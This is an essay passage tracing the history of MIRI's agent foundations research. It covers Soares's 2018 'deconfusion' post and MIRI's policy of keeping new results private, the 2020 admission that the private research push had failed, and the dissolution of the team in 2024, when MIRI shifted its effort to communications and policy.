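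The new motive changed the case for the work, but less than the word "puzzle" suggests. The danger from AI was still the reason for the research, and MIRI had already described the problems as exercises in understanding before 2018. The standard for success did change. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a theory that could justify confidence in a real system, while Demski and Garrabrant wanted concepts that would leave its builders less confused.

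### Deconfusion in private

The objection about speeding up AI development had some support inside the field. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave this objection as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. MIRI also took it seriously, and announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them.

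Soares explained the policy in the same update that introduced the word "deconfusion" to many readers. He defined deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For instance, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity and could not have said what happens when you subtract it from both sides of an equation. A student today can learn to avoid that confusion in a few lessons because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

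Whether it is safe to publish such concepts depends on what else they make possible. Soares compared them to interval arithmetic and probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is given as between 1.97 and 2.03. This keeps track of errors but does not make any calculation faster, and a safety theory like it would be harmless to share. Probability theory, however, helped people invent modern machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody would publish the conversation.

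Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for. The policy's effect is visible in the update itself, where he mentions that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem but leaves the details for a paper that he promised would be out "eventually".

The secrecy did not result from the new framing. A MIRI board member quoted by Soares said the institute had already tried to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it in 2016. The policy also had much to do with separate projects, in which MIRI was building software to test its ideas and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, that would be easier to understand and align. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of this work about three years earlier. Soares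 described the work as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles, and said that the study of embedded agency would continue alongside it.

### MIRI leaves the problems to others

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Bensinger later explained that progress had been too slow. He added that MIRI as a whole had diversified away from the agent foundations agenda years before, although Garrabrant, Demski and others had kept working on related problems. Soares was describing the failure of the newer programme, which is weak evidence about whether the problems in "Embedded Agency" were worth studying.

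The agent foundations team survived until 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that the institute had "eliminated" the team as part of a change of strategy. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) describes the new strategy and several new teams set up to carry it out. The institute now put most of its effort into communications and policy, to try to stop the development of dangerous AI.

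This change had little to do with how anyone had presented the research. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This view counts against engineering approaches as much as against Garrabrant's science, so a list of practical problems in the style of 2014 would probably have fared no better.

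The decision surprised a reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), who argued that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, and that future researchers would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Garrabrant's account of the research strengthens this argument. If slow, exploratory work is most useful when advanced AI is far away, a successful pause would provide the best conditions for it. But the argument shows only that somebody should fund the research. An institute that doesn't expect a pause without a political campaign can still reasonably spend its own money on the campaign.

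In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. In spring 2026, MIRI's staff page still listed two people under "Research", Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had co-written the 2014 agenda, but both of the people who wrote "Embedded Agency" had left.
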